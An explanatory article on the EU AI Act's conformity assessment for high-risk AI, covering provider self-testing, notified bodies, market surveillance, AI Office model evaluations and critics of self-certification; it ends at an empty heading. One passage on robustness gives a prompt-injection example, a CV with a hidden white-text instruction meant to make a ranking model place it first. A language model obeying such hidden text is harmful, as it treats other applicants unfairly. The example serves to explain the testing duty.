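# Can the EU AI Act's conformity assessment oversee high-risk AI systems without testing their models?

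## How the AI Act approves high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act bans nine AI practices, sets disclosure rules for some others, and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Before a company may sell a high-risk system in the EU, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. EU law already requires similar checks for toys, lifts and medical devices.

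A software company might license a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, from another company and use it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer could then buy the tool, feed in several hundred CVs and interview the twenty highest-ranked applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. It adds that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision wronged someone.

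Under the Act, the software company assesses this tool itself. No outside body has to examine it before sale, and nobody independent has to test whether its language model, for instance, marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Critics say this leaves regulators with documents about the product and no independent test of the model inside it. Defenders reply that the Act already requires companies to test, and that the company's working methods and the employer's use of the tool matter more than a test of the model on its own.

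### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, which in the example is the language model. An AI system is the complete product built around one or more models. The ranking tool is a system that includes the language model, the code that extracts text from a CV, the software company's instructions for the model, the cut-off score and the screen on which a recruiter reads the results. Two companies can build different systems on the same model.

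The AI Act works mainly with the concept of an AI system, and its high-risk requirements apply to systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, reproduces the definitions in Article 3. The article defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It has no separate definition of an AI model, only of a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can integrate into their own products. A separate chapter of the Act governs general-purpose models.

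The Act also divides responsibility between companies. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The software company is the provider of the ranking tool, and the employer is its deployer. The company that trained the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model and has no duty to assess the ranking tool.

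This leaves the software company responsible for a product whose central component it did not make and may not be able to inspect. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify in a written contract what information, technical access and other help the model's supplier will give, so that the software company can meet its obligations. Since the Digital Omnibus, a supplier that breaches this duty can be fined.

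### What makes a system high-risk

Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers who follow the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* first determine whether their software is an AI system and what purpose they have specified for it. A tool sold for ranking applicants is high-risk under these rules, but a language model offered for general use does not become high-risk merely because someone could use it that way.

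An AI system can become high-risk in two ways, both set out in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 6*. The first, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. AI in a surgical robot is a typical case.

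The Digital Omnibus narrowed this first route. A component now has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control do not count, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety always does. The route also does not apply when a product needs third-party assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals.

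Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, the public authority that vets assessment bodies in Germany, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that this route produces a risk classification that does not adequately consider risks specific to AI. Whether the AI in a product is high-risk depends on whether an older law already required an outside check of the product, and the legislators who wrote that law may not have had AI in mind. The article covers the Act as it stood before the Digital Omnibus, but that amendment kept the condition that Jacobs and colleagues criticise.

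The second way, in Article 6(2), depends on the field of use. Annex III lists eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the annex names particular uses. The ranking tool falls under point 4.

Article 6(3) contains an exemption from this second route. A system in an Annex III area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of completed human work; it detects patterns in past human decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review; or it does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that only converts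 CVs into a uniform layout could plausibly qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which in EU data protection law means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's performance at work. A tool that scores applicants on their suitability for a job profiles them, so it stays high-risk.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and hand over the reasoning if a national authority requests it. The Digital Omnibus kept this registration duty but shortened the form.

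On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with worked examples for both routes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, but notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who carries out the conformity assessment

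A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum and the compliance-software company OneTrust, lists requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements include testing, which the provider must do.

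For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, reprints the annex in its guide for companies. The provider first verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products) complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

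In the alternative procedure, set out in Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is a public or private organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The provider can normally choose which notified body to use.

Harmonised standards affect which procedure applies. They are technical specifications that a recognised European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a legal presumption that its system meets the corresponding requirements. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can write substitutes called common specifications. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), reports that only one harmonised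 standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

The table below shows how the amended Article 43 divides the work of conformity assessment. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 43*, still has the older wording for products under Annex I, so the last two rows follow the Digital Omnibus instead.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
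| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (including the ranking tool) | The provider, by internal control |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider, by internal control, or a notified body; the provider chooses |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), in other cases | A notified body |
| Annex I, Section A (such as medical devices, toys and lifts) | Whoever the product's own sector law designates; the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment |
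| Annex I, Section B (such as vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery) | Nobody under the AI Act; sector law alone governs the assessment |

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are thus the only Annex III systems that can involve a notified body. As long as there are no harmonised standards or common specifications, their providers must use one. If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority (a public body that checks products already on sale) takes the notified body's place.

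A high-risk AI system in a product covered by Section A of Annex I may not be checked by an outside body. The system is classified as high-risk because its product requires third-party assessment, but some sector laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards throughout. The Digital Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, provided that the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements. If a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the sector's procedure applies.

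Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, the same "CE" that appears on toys and chargers. The provider uses the marking to indicate that the system conforms to the Act and to any other EU product law that requires the mark, and the product can then circulate throughout the single market. AESIA describes the marking as a key indicator of conformity "but not a test". The ranking tool's CE marking would be based entirely on the software company's own assessment.

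The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. When the supplier of the language model releases a new version, the software company therefore has to work out whether a change it did not make affects the ranking tool's compliance.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission change this allocation without a new law by requiring systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to undergo all or part of the notified-body procedure. In doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.

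### Where the procedure came from

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, the Act was meant to create a uniform legal framework for developing, marketing and using AI in conformity with EU values. The drafters based its approval procedures on the New Legislative Framework, the template for much of the EU's product law since 2008. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, one part of this framework governs the accreditation of assessment bodies, most of them private. Another provides standard definitions, standard duties for manufacturers and a set of assessment procedures from which legislators choose for each sector.

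Part of the motive was to avoid assessing the same product twice. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission had noted that AI would be built into products the EU already regulated under other laws, and that a separate AI check would duplicate the existing one. Because the AI Act shares its template with most of those laws, a notified body that examines an AI-based medical device can cover the requirements of both the Act and medical device law in a single procedure. Serban and colleagues cite recital 124 of the Act, where the stated aim is to "minimize the burden on operators and avoid any possible duplication".

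The Digital Omnibus takes this further by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where providers of AI in Section A products may set aside some AI Act requirements because sector law protects people equally well. It also removes machinery from the Act's direct assessment regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

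The aim of avoiding duplicate assessments explains the procedure for medical devices much better than the one for the ranking tool, because no earlier product law required an assessment of recruitment software. Annex III extended the template to new areas, where the feared harm is often an unfair decision rather than an injury. According to the European Parliament timeline, the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, so the Act has one regime for the ranking tool and another for the language model inside it.

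### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The original Act would have applied them to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. As of December 2026, therefore, no provider has had to complete a conformity assessment under the Act, and there is no record of how such assessments turn out in practice.

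If the software company lawfully sells its first copy of the ranking tool before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the tool after that date without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Neither Article 111 nor the recital that explains it specifies whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

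## What must be tested, by whom and when

The provider of a high-risk AI system must test the system as a whole before sale, but no article of the Act requires it to test the model separately. For most of these systems, no outsider has to test anything before sale. Some outsiders have powers to test, but for high-risk systems they can access the model itself only as a last resort, if at all.

How much outside testing a product may face depends mostly on its category. The ranking tool for job applicants needs none before sale, but a face-recognition system may need some. Suppose a company sells football stadiums software that photographs visitors at the entrance and uses a face-matching network to compare each face with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, which point 1 of Annex III lists as high-risk where EU and national law permit its use.

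### The provider's own tests

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life, and paragraphs 6 to 8 make testing part of it. The Digital Omnibus leaves these paragraphs unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The tests must help the provider choose measures against the risks it has found, and must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider can test at any point in development, but must do so before sale. It may also test the system in real-world conditions, subject to the safeguards in Article 60.

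Under Article 9(8), the provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act defines neither term. A metric is a quantity the test measures, such as an error rate, and a probabilistic threshold is presumably a limit on how often the system may go wrong. For the ranking tool, the software company could write pairs of CVs that differ only in a year of parental leave, then measure how much less often the CVs with the leave reach the top twenty. Before the test, it could decide to rework the tool if the gap exceeds two percentage points. Setting the limit first prevents the company from choosing one to fit the results.

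The choice of limit strongly affects the number of false alarms. A stadium that checks 20,000 visitors against a list of 500 banned fans makes ten million comparisons per game. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, the stewards will receive about 100 false alarms, compared with about ten if it wrongly matches one in a million. The provider also decides how certain it wants to be that the error rate is below the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, it needs roughly 300,000 independent comparisons of different people's faces with no false matches.

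The Act sets no numerical pass marks. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 9(5) requires measures that leave a remaining risk "judged to be acceptable". Under internal control, the provider makes both judgements. Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not require anyone to use them. Harmonised standards could add more precise methods or limits, but none on accuracy had appeared by October 2026. Two companies could therefore test similar ranking tools against very different limits and both conclude that their products comply.

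Article 15(3) gives buyers some protection by requiring the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. An employer can use this information to compare two ranking tools only if their providers happen to measure the same thing.

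Although the testing duty refers to systems, some of the requirements also concern the model. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against manipulated training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the AI model err. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction in white text in a CV to make the language model rank that CV first. The software company can hardly show that its tool resists this trick without trying it, which partly tests the language model's behaviour. But the company can run this test on the finished tool, and nothing obliges it to examine the model separately.

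Test data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors under Article 10(3). Article 3 defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system before sale. In context, "independent" seems to mean that the developers keep these data separate from the data they used to train and tune the system, not that an independent person does the evaluation.

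Testing for discrimination can require sensitive information that companies normally may not process. For example, to find out whether the ranking tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the software company may need to know which applicants in its test data have a disability. Article 4a of the Act, added by the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows this in exceptional cases. The company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and it must protect the sensitive data and delete them afterwards. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a similar permission. The amendment extended it, under the same safeguards, to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, but did not oblige them to look for bias.

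Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the testing procedures, the test data and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. It must include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also state how accurate the system is for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used, justify the choice of metrics and explain how the provider used or modified pre-trained components from other companies. The file on the ranking tool must therefore cover the language model, but it need not include any test of that model in isolation. Small and medium-sized companies may present the file in a simplified form, and since the Digital Omnibus, so may somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

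### Internal control adds no test

The ranking tool is assessed through internal control under Annex VI, in which the provider makes three checks, none of which is a test. The provider judges whether the system meets the requirements by examining "the information contained in the technical documentation", which includes the results of tests that the provider itself designed, ran and signed.

The company does not have to send the file to anyone before sale. It must register the tool in the EU database and upload the information listed in Annex VIII, which includes a description of the tool's purpose, a concise account of its inputs and operating logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Annex VIII does not require test reports. Unless an authority asks for more, the accuracy figures in the instructions are therefore the main test results that outsiders can see. For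 systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the provider does not even have to upload the instructions.

The software company may commission an independent laboratory or test the language model separately through the interface over which it licenses the model. How deeply it can examine the model depends on the technical access its contract with the supplier provides. The company must also continue testing after the tool goes on sale. Article 15(1) requires the tool to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and the quality management system must specify which tests the company carries out before, during and after development, and how often. If the supplier replaces the language model with a new version, the old test reports no longer describe the current product.

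The internal route therefore imposes legally binding obligations, but it relies on the company to work out what to check in its own product. If the company doesn't think to compare CVs with and without parental leave, Annex VI doesn't require an outside assessor who might suggest it.

### What a notified body may do

Until suitable standards exist, the maker of the stadium software must follow Annex VII and apply to a notified body. If it sold the same software to the police for searching recorded footage, it would apply to a market surveillance authority instead. Under Article 74(8), this is a data protection authority or another authority that member states designate under comparable conditions. The same public authority would check the product before sale and supervise it afterwards.

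The notified body's designation must cover the product. The Digital Omnibus added Annex XIV, which lists the codes used for designation. The list distinguishes remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Further codes cover the underlying technology, with separate entries for systems that process images and video and systems that use generative AI. A body competent to assess conventional image recognition may therefore lack the designation for a system built on a general-purpose model.

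Under point 3 of Annex VII, the notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system. It then examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system, and points 4.3 to 4.5 give it increasingly intrusive powers:

- Under point 4.3, it receives full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its task, if appropriate by remote access.
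- Under point 4.4, it may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate".
- Under point 4.5, it may obtain access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, these means must have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request.

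A model's parameters are the numbers, often many millions, that it acquires in training and that determine its outputs. The notified body can run some tests without them. For example, it could collect its own photographs, run them through the finished stadium software and count the false matches for women and men or for people with lighter and darker skin. Point 4.4 covers such a test, and other means need not have failed first.

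With access to the parameters, the notified body could also compute, for example, which tiny changes to a photograph make the network mistake one person for another. The last-resort rule in point 4.5 covers this kind of examination. Its wording does not distinguish between inspecting the parameters and sending queries to the bare model, so a provider could argue that the notified body must exhaust all other options before doing either.

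An outside test is therefore possible for the stadium software but not certain. If the provider's reports convince the notified body, it can approve the product by assessing the documentation, without running its own tests. It then issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". Under Article 34(2), notified bodies must also avoid unnecessary burdens for providers while keeping the rigour that the Act requires. How often they will find the reports unsatisfactory and run tests will depend on their own practice, which has yet to develop.

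The certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the provider can apply for extensions. While the certificate is valid, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, such as a new face-matching network. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under point 5, the notified body also audits the provider periodically, with access to the premises where the provider develops and tests the system. It may run additional tests on the certified product during these audits, but again it does not have to.

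All this outside scrutiny would become optional if suitable standards appeared and the provider fully applied them. The stadium software would then need no more outside testing before sale than the ranking tool does.

### Products with their own safety laws

For AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, Article 43(3) adds parts of Annex VII to the product's existing assessment. Which parts of Annex VII to add became an issue during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus.

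The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have dropped points 4.3 to 4.5 for these products. A notified body examining an AI-based medical device would have lost its express rights under the AI Act to see the training data, to run its own tests when the manufacturer's tests did not satisfy it, and to access the trained model as a last resort. It would have had to rely on whatever rights the sector law gave it. Officials of the German Accreditation Body criticised the deletion.

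The European Parliament and the Council kept the three points. The adopted text also applies points 3 and 5 of Annex VII, under which notified bodies assess the provider's quality management system and audit it periodically. It also keeps the rule that if a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying for a new assessment. In recital 18, the EU describes the amendment of this paragraph as a technical correction that brings the assessment into line with the provider's duties elsewhere in the Act. Unlike the Commission's proposal, however, the amendment keeps the only provisions in the Act that give notified bodies access to the trained models in these products.

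The powers have an effect only if a notified body takes part, not where a manufacturer assesses its own product. They also do not extend to machinery. The Commission may limit certain requirements, including those on testing and accuracy in Articles 9 and 15, where sector law protects people equally well.

Notified bodies that already work under a sector law may assess these systems without waiting for a designation under the AI Act, provided their existing notification covered certain criteria in Article 31. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for their products begin to apply.

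### Tests after sale

National authorities gain their own powers once a product is on the market. Article 74(12) entitles a market surveillance authority to full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for its work. Article 74(13) lets it obtain the source code on a reasoned request if the code is necessary to assess conformity and if tests and audits based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

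Neither paragraph mentions the trained model's parameters, although Annex VII does. Parameters result from training and are distinct from the source code that programmers write. An authority might argue that its general investigative powers cover the parameters, but the Act does not settle this.

An authority can run many tests without the provider's cooperation. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, allows authorities to buy samples of a product, under a cover identity if necessary, and to reverse-engineer them. Article 74(5) of the AI Act adds that they may exercise this power remotely. For example, an authority could pose as an employer, subscribe to a CV-ranking tool and feed it pairs of CVs that differ in one detail. This would be an independent test of the system. The Act leaves such checks to the authority's discretion and sets no minimum number.

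Article 79 requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not prescribe a method, so the authority can test the system or review only the documents. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a set deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not take adequate action, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market. Under Article 82, it can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

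A separate route starts with the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies. Suppose a mother whose application failed suspects the ranking tool penalised her for time off. The equality body can ask for the tool's documentation. Since the Digital Omnibus, such requests under the Act go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider if necessary. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws.

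If the documents are insufficient to establish whether someone has infringed EU law on fundamental rights, Article 77(3) allows the equality body to make a reasoned request for a test of the system "through technical means". The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. This is the closest that the provisions on the ranking tool come to a right to an independent test. But it applies only after the tool is in use, and only once someone has become suspicious and found the documents insufficient.

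A test of this kind might show that the tool marks down parents but not why. The cause could be the software company's instructions, the cut-off score or the language model. If the market surveillance authority cannot complete its investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3). The AI Office can enforce access to the information and must, within 30 days, pass on whatever it considers relevant. This procedure does not give the authority the right to test the supplier's model itself.

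### The AI Office's part in testing systems

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising two groups of AI systems under Article 75(1). The first is systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, with several exceptions, including AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The second is systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines.

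The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for "conformity assessments and tests" of these systems before sale, but only for high-risk systems that already require third-party assessment under Article 43. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider. Article 75(1e) does not specify what tests they should run, and recital 35 mentions only pre-market conformity assessments.

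Very few products meet both conditions. If the company behind the language model sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the company would still assess it by internal control, without an outside test. The stadium software needs third-party assessment, but its face-matching network does only one job and is not a general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore have no role unless the software formed part of a very large platform. Among Annex III systems, the new rule mainly affects biometric systems that are part of very large platforms or that a general-purpose model's provider builds on its own model.

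Article 75a gives the AI Office broader powers after sale. It has the same powers as a national market surveillance authority and can use them on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and appoint external experts and auditors to help with monitoring. To enforce an inspection or a formal demand for information, it can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide annual turnover, calculated per day. If the language model's maker did sell its own ranking tool, the AI Office could use these powers to investigate the tool thoroughly once it was on the market.

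### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The Act does require tests of models, but in its chapter on general-purpose models. Providers of these models, except those of certain open-source models, must document how they tested the model and what their evaluation found, and give this file to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model receive different documents, which must enable them to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII does not list evaluation results among the minimum contents of these documents, so the software company may have to find out for itself how the language model treats CVs.

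Article 55 adds an explicit duty to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whose effects could spread across the EU at scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Here too, the provider must evaluate the model itself, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, to identify and reduce systemic risks. It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously.

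Article 92 goes further by allowing the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which member states sit. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 92*, summarises the two purposes as assessing compliance and investigating systemic risks. The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if it has already requested information from the provider and found it insufficient. It can investigate systemic risks only if the model is one with systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work for either purpose. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

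The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what access the Commission can demand for such an evaluation. This includes the model's weights (its main parameters), its source code, its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. When it appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an online copy of the regulation, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

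These powers are far stronger than those of a notified body under Annex VII, but they serve a different purpose. Under Article 88(2), a national authority investigating the ranking tool can ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers if this is necessary and proportionate. The Commission would still need one of the two grounds in Article 92. If a language model undervalues applicants who took parental leave, that is not obviously a systemic risk, and a suspicion that it does so does not alone show that the model's provider has broken its own obligations.

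The face-matching network in the stadium software falls outside Article 92 because it is not a general-purpose model. A notified body can assess that software for its actual purpose, but can demand access to the model only when all other means of checking conformity have failed. By contrast, the Commission may be able to evaluate the model in the ranking tool, but probably not for its fairness in hiring.

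The table below summarises the powers and duties to test under the amended Act. The provisions on high-risk systems take practical effect from December 2027, when the requirements for those systems begin to apply.

| Who tests | What | When | With what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system (Articles 9 and 15) | The system | Before sale; afterwards as its quality management system specifies | Its own product and data; access to another company's model depends on the contract |
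| Notified body, for biometric systems and Annex I, Section A products that go through third-party assessment (Annex VII) | The system, if the provider's tests do not satisfy it; optional further tests during audits | Before sale and while the certificate is valid | Documentation and relevant data; the trained model and its parameters as a last resort |
| Market surveillance authority (Articles 74 and 79) | The system | After sale, on its own initiative or when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Documentation, data and purchased samples; source code if other means are insufficient |
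| Market surveillance authority, at the request of a fundamental rights body (Article 77(3)) | The system | After sale, if documents cannot settle whether an infringement has occurred | The same powers as in the row above |
| Notified body acting for the AI Office (Article 75(1e)) | Systems under Article 75(1) that already need third-party assessment | Before sale | No special access rules beyond those of the applicable assessment |
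| AI Office (Article 75a) | Systems under Article 75(1) | After sale | The powers of a market surveillance authority, plus orders to give access to the system and explain it |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The model, for systemic risks | As part of its continuing duties for the model | Its own model |
| AI Office or independent experts (Article 92) | A general-purpose model | When requested information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks | Interfaces, source code and weights, up to the access that the provider's employees have |

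## The case that assessment on paper is weak oversight

Before the CV-ranking tool goes on sale, the only party that has to test it is the company that wants to sell it. Critics of the Act start from this fact. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but its strongest version, applied to internal control, has four premises:

1. The provider controls the evidence. It chooses the metrics, the thresholds and the test data, runs the tests, writes the technical documentation and then judges whether the documentation shows compliance.
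2. Someone who only reads the documentation can find gaps and contradictions in it, but cannot discover a failure that nobody tested for.
3. The provider gains from a favourable result, because it cannot lawfully sell the system without one.
4. Nobody without that interest has to test the system before sale.

The critics conclude that a CE marking adds little independent information about how a system behaves, even when the provider is honest. A company that overlooked parental leave in its tests could write an accurate file, and its customers would still learn nothing about how the tool treats parents.

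### Who makes the argument

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) analysed the Commission's proposal and found almost no situations in which a provider would need a notified body designated under the Act. It noted that even makers of biometric systems might never need one if standards arrived in time. The standards came late, but providers of the other systems in Annex III can still almost always assess themselves. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (Hartmann et al., 2024) calls this first-party auditing, the auditors' term for an organisation auditing itself.

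In *The European Union's AI Act*, the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung classify the Act as "meta-regulation", a technique in which the law sets broad binding goals and requires companies to build internal controls that meet them. The rationale is that a company understands its own product best. But the company also gets to interpret the law, for example by deciding how much remaining risk of unfair rejections is "acceptable". Smuha and Yeung describe public authorities as "twice-removed" from where most of the compliance work happens.

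They also supply the best support for the premise about reading. They cite Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, who observed that audits of this type test the quality of a company's internal systems rather than of its product. They also cite Andrew Hopkins on safety cases, the written arguments with which operators of hazardous plants justify their safety measures. Hopkins wrote that without scrutiny by an independent regulator, such a document "may not be worth the paper it is written on".

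A market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. Without such a reason, it may still test purchased samples, but it does not have to, and this weakens oversight. Smuha and Yeung overstate the weakness when they write that an authority cannot evaluate a system without such a reason. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, doubts that authorities will have the time and resources to test providers' claims systematically.

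Wachter objects mainly to the rules that providers test against. Companies dominate the committees that write these harmonised standards, then certify their own compliance with them. Wachter also shows how much the choice of metric matters. In earlier work, Wachter and colleagues examined twenty popular measures of bias and found that thirteen did not meet the requirements of European and UK non-discrimination law. A provider could pick one of the thirteen in good faith, pass its own test and sell a tool that discriminates unlawfully.

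Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) apply the argument directly to Article 43 in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute for the digital society. They argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, and give two examples of harm that outsiders exposed and internal checks did not: a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and applicant-screening software from the US company Workday. The Workday example is weaker than they suggest. They write as though a court had confirmed a discriminatory effect, but the legal commentary they cite reports only that a court conditionally certified a collective age discrimination claim, a procedural step that did not decide whether the software discriminated. Two cases picked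 because outsiders found something also cannot show how often internal checks fail.

The testing industry makes the same case. TÜV-Verband represents Germany's technical inspection companies, several of which work as notified bodies. In *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), its position paper for the final negotiations on the Act, the association argued that only independent testing can exclude a provider's conflicts of interest, and asked for compulsory certification of all high-risk systems. The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA says in a notice, *August 1, 2024* (2024), that certificates based only on "paper audits" do not suit high-risk AI, and that an assessment must also cover how the system functions and performs.

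These companies would earn money from the tests they recommend. TÜV-Verband's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), describes its work on the Digital Omnibus as representing the viewpoint of independent assessment bodies. Two of the nine people who wrote the Weizenbaum paper also work for a TÜV testing company. By the critics' own reasoning, a party that profits from a conclusion should not be the only one to vouch for it. But vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, which does not sell such tests, also called for more external assessment when the Act was in draft.

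### What a self-awarded mark is worth

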